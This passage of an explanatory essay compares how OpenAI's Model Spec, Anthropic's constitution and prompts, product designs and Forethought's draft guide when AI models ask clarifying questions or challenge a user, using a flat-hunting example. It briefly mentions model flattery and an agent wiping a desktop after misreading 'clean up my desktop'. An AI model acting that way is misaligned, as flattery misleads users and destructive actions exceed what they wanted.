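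Left to themselves, the clinicians used the model to look things up or confirm what they already thought, not to test their reasoning. They gave it plenty of detail about the case, then scanned the reply for one supporting fact and moved on. More clarifying questions from the model probably wouldn't have helped much, because it already had the information.

Clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers changed the set-up. In one version, the model played a specialist and the clinician wrote it a formal note, as they would to a colleague. Similarly, in the investment study by Reicherts and colleagues, people had to write down a plan before the assistant commented on it. Visual displays also helped clinicians inspect and criticise the AI's reasoning, partly because they could take in several factors at once. They disliked statements of probability and displays with several layers.

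The study didn't count how many diagnoses were correct, and 12 people are too few to show how common these habits are. The clinicians were also working on invented cases while a researcher watched. That should, if anything, have made them more careful than usual, so their quick scanning for confirmation is hard to dismiss.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It has ranked asking and disagreeing differently since at least February 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in that month's version. "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" was a guideline, the weakest type of rule, and the rule against sycophancy ranked one level higher.

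A model can set a guideline aside if the context suggests that the user would want it to, but it should depart from a higher-ranking rule of this type only if the user says so. Under that version, the assistant could skip its questions if Maya seemed to be in a hurry, but it could not flatter her just because her tone suggested she would like it.

OpenAI (2025) gave a more specific test in the October 2025 version for agents, which can do damage while acting on a misunderstanding. The assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In the example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The test is close to the value of information because it directs questions at the assumptions that affect what the assistant does. However, it leaves the assistant to decide how much risk justifies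 a question.

OpenAI revised the document twice more in the second half of 2026. In August, according to *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as Maya's belief that the Mill Lane bus runs all night. The larger revision came on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

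The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes this faithfulness as understanding what people want instead of following their words literally. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

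*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the changes in detail. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user if it expects them to regret the request on reflection or has found an opportunity they might want.

The most relevant passage concerns the gap between what people ask for and what they would want after thinking about it. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise overlooked consequences and "help the user reflect", but it must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So the assistant may ask Maya whether she has thought about sleeping above a bar, but it shouldn't drop Station Road from the list because it predicts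 she will come to hate it.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples are too easy because several considerations all point to the same answer. This is a serious weakness because the document relies so heavily on judgement. Pausing before an angry email is sent is an easy decision. It would be more useful to know what OpenAI wants the assistant to do when the user is calm, has given a reason, and is probably still making a mistake.

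The document also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that, on the day of the October revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. The change covered people on the free and cheapest plans and those who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. Users can therefore get different behaviour even when a written rule against flattery applies to everyone.

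### Anthropic's constitution and prompts

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that emphasizes the character it wants the model to have. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and pay attention to the goals behind them. It should point out when a plan looks mistaken but respect the person's decision. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" whenever it disagrees with someone.

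The constitution also covers long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste hours. Claude should look for a way to ask its question and keep working while it waits, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be more cautious with destructive actions. This fits Wang and colleagues' result that a busy agent should often ask sooner than an idle one.

Anthropic gives more concrete instructions in the system prompts it publishes for its Claude apps. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In late 2025, Anthropic used these prompts to instruct Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question in a reply.

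The limit of one question has some support, because a SymptomAI participant who was asked a list of questions answered only the last. The evidence counts somewhat against answering first, since most participants in Sayres and colleagues' study didn't reply to questions that came with a long answer. If Maya gets three paragraphs about Mill Lane followed by "Will you be working nights?", she may never answer the question.

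These prompts also make it harder to compare laboratory tests with everyday use. Researchers usually test a model through the API, where the consumer apps' prompts don't apply. A test can therefore show that Claude, without instructions, rarely asks questions, while people using the app get a version that Anthropic has instructed on when to ask.

Google has published less guidance of this kind. Its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, at least in the 2025 version, dealt mainly with harmful content and gave little help in deciding when the assistant should ask a question instead of answering. Microsoft published a rulebook for its own AI in September 2026.

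### Questions built into products

Product designers can make some of these choices in advance instead of leaving them to the model. When OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025, the tool typically asked a few questions before it started searching. A report could take up to half an hour, so a misunderstanding would waste much more of the user's time than answering the questions would.

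Google's Deep Research, launched in Gemini two months earlier, instead showed the user a research plan to edit or approve. The plan is a proposal that the user can correct before the program starts the research. This works well for someone who can't list their requirements but will notice if one is missing, and much less well for someone who approves plans without reading them.

AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes a plan mode, in which the agent works much like an ordinary chatbot, and an automatic mode, in which it takes several steps without approval. Claude Code asks for clarification as needed in both modes. Since late 2025 it has also had a tool for asking multiple-choice questions, which gives the user a few short options and a way to type another answer.

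Multiple-choice questions take less effort to answer, so by decision theory more of them should be worth asking. But the options also affect which answers seem normal. If the assistant offers Maya "close to work", "low rent" and "quiet street", she may not think to type that her sister needs somewhere to sleep at weekends. Zheng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in the experiment where people who had answered questions spent less time checking the result. A product that makes answering quicker still needs some way to get people to read the result.

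### Forethought's rules for important decisions

The companies' documents cover uses from recipes to software, so they have limited room for advice on major decisions. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, drafted text on such advice in *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026). Its author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative.

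The draft describes the assistant as a thoughtful adviser who doesn't make the decision. It should often ask clarifying questions, but if the person wants a recommendation and has given enough context, it should recommend something. Beyond that, the draft covers four kinds of challenge:

- If someone presents a choice between two things, the assistant can suggest other options, including ways to get more information.
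- It can mention a bias that may be affecting them, framed as something anyone in their position might face.
- If the decision is unusually important, it can ask whether the person should be making it quickly, alone or with the information they have.
- It can raise effects on other people, but must be open about the fact that this goes beyond the question.

The third reflects a theme that recurred when the author imagined people asking for advice: the assistant should often get them to consider whether they were approaching the decision the right way. The author notes that this matches advice on important decisions from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. The draft limits such challenges because they could be annoying when unwanted. Its test for each one is whether the user would thank the assistant for it, "either now or in hindsight".

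The author wrote four scenarios, described the advice an ideal assistant would give, and compared that with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

| Scenario | What the author found missing |
|---|---|
| The head of an AI company considers pausing development after worrying test results | The models analysed the strategy at length but rarely questioned the decision process or mentioned biases |
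| A senator's aide has to pick two or three health bills to prioritise | A couple of models mentioned the benefits of a pandemic bill, but only in passing |
| An executive has to divide computing power between teams | The models gave firm opinions on the details instead of asking about constraints or the process |
| A product manager at a bank wants to do something else | The answers were acceptable but explored too little of what was behind the wish to leave |

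The author suspects that the document attached in the third scenario distracted the models from the larger question. This would fit Su and Cardie's finding that models asked questions even less often when they had Wikipedia passages to read.

The comparison is informal. One person wrote the scenarios, decided what a good answer contained and judged the models against it, and no decision-maker used any of the advice. The ideal answer to the head of the AI company also contains eleven questions, from whether to involve the board to how the person is feeling, and someone under that much pressure might well find it exhausting. The reply to the product manager is easier to use because it sets out several directions and includes a question about what is behind the wish to leave, with four possible reasons to choose from.

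The example about computing power best shows how far a challenge should go. The assistant first asks whether the executive could change how the decision gets made. The executive says there is no time and asks for a recommendation. The assistant recommends a meaningful increase for the team working on AI safety and admits that it is partly thinking of the benefit to society. When the executive rejects this, the assistant disagrees on one point, then helps to explain the smaller allocation honestly.

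That exchange respects the executive's authority, but it also shows how an adviser's own priorities can enter the advice. Forethought cares about AI safety, and its ideal assistant leans towards funding it. Because the assistant is open about this motive, the executive can discount the advice. But openness doesn't settle which of the many possible effects on society the assistant should mention, and another organisation would have chosen different ones.

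The draft's test of gratitude is also hard to apply. Forethought tells the assistant to hold back if it expects a challenge to frustrate the user, but the person most attached to a bad plan may be the most frustrated. Counting thanks given "in hindsight" addresses that case, though the assistant then has to predict what the person will think later. OpenAI allows a model to consider such predictions but forbids it to act as though they had already come true. Forethought's position is much the same, since it has the assistant help even when it disagrees, unless helping would cause serious harm.

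### One request under three sets of rules

In her original message, Maya gave the assistant a budget and a date and said she wanted somewhere nice and quiet. The rules suggest different replies to it.

| Rules | A reply that fits them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Show Mill Lane and Station Road, because the request could be about quiet or about an easy trip to work |
| Anthropic's late-2025 prompts | Recommend Mill Lane, then ask whether she will be working days or nights |
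| Forethought's draft | Point out that a year's lease is a big commitment in a city she barely knows, and ask whether she could rent a room for a month first |

Each reply would be defensible under the other two sets of rules. A model following the Model Spec may ask about her shifts if it considers clarification necessary, and one following Forethought's draft may recommend Mill Lane at once if it thinks it has enough context. Under all three, the assistant should tell her about the night bus, and the final choice is hers. The rules differ mostly in the default they set, and the assistant has to decide when a request is ambiguous enough, or a decision important enough, to depart from that default.

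Horvitz's formula would give an assistant a threshold only if it could estimate the probabilities and losses. Written rules avoid these estimates by using phrases like "as appropriate", which two careful readers could interpret differently for the same message. Developers could reduce this disagreement by publishing pairs of cases that differ in one respect. For example, the assistant should simply list some flats if Maya is choosing which to view on Saturday, but should first ask about her shifts if she is going to sign a lease tonight.
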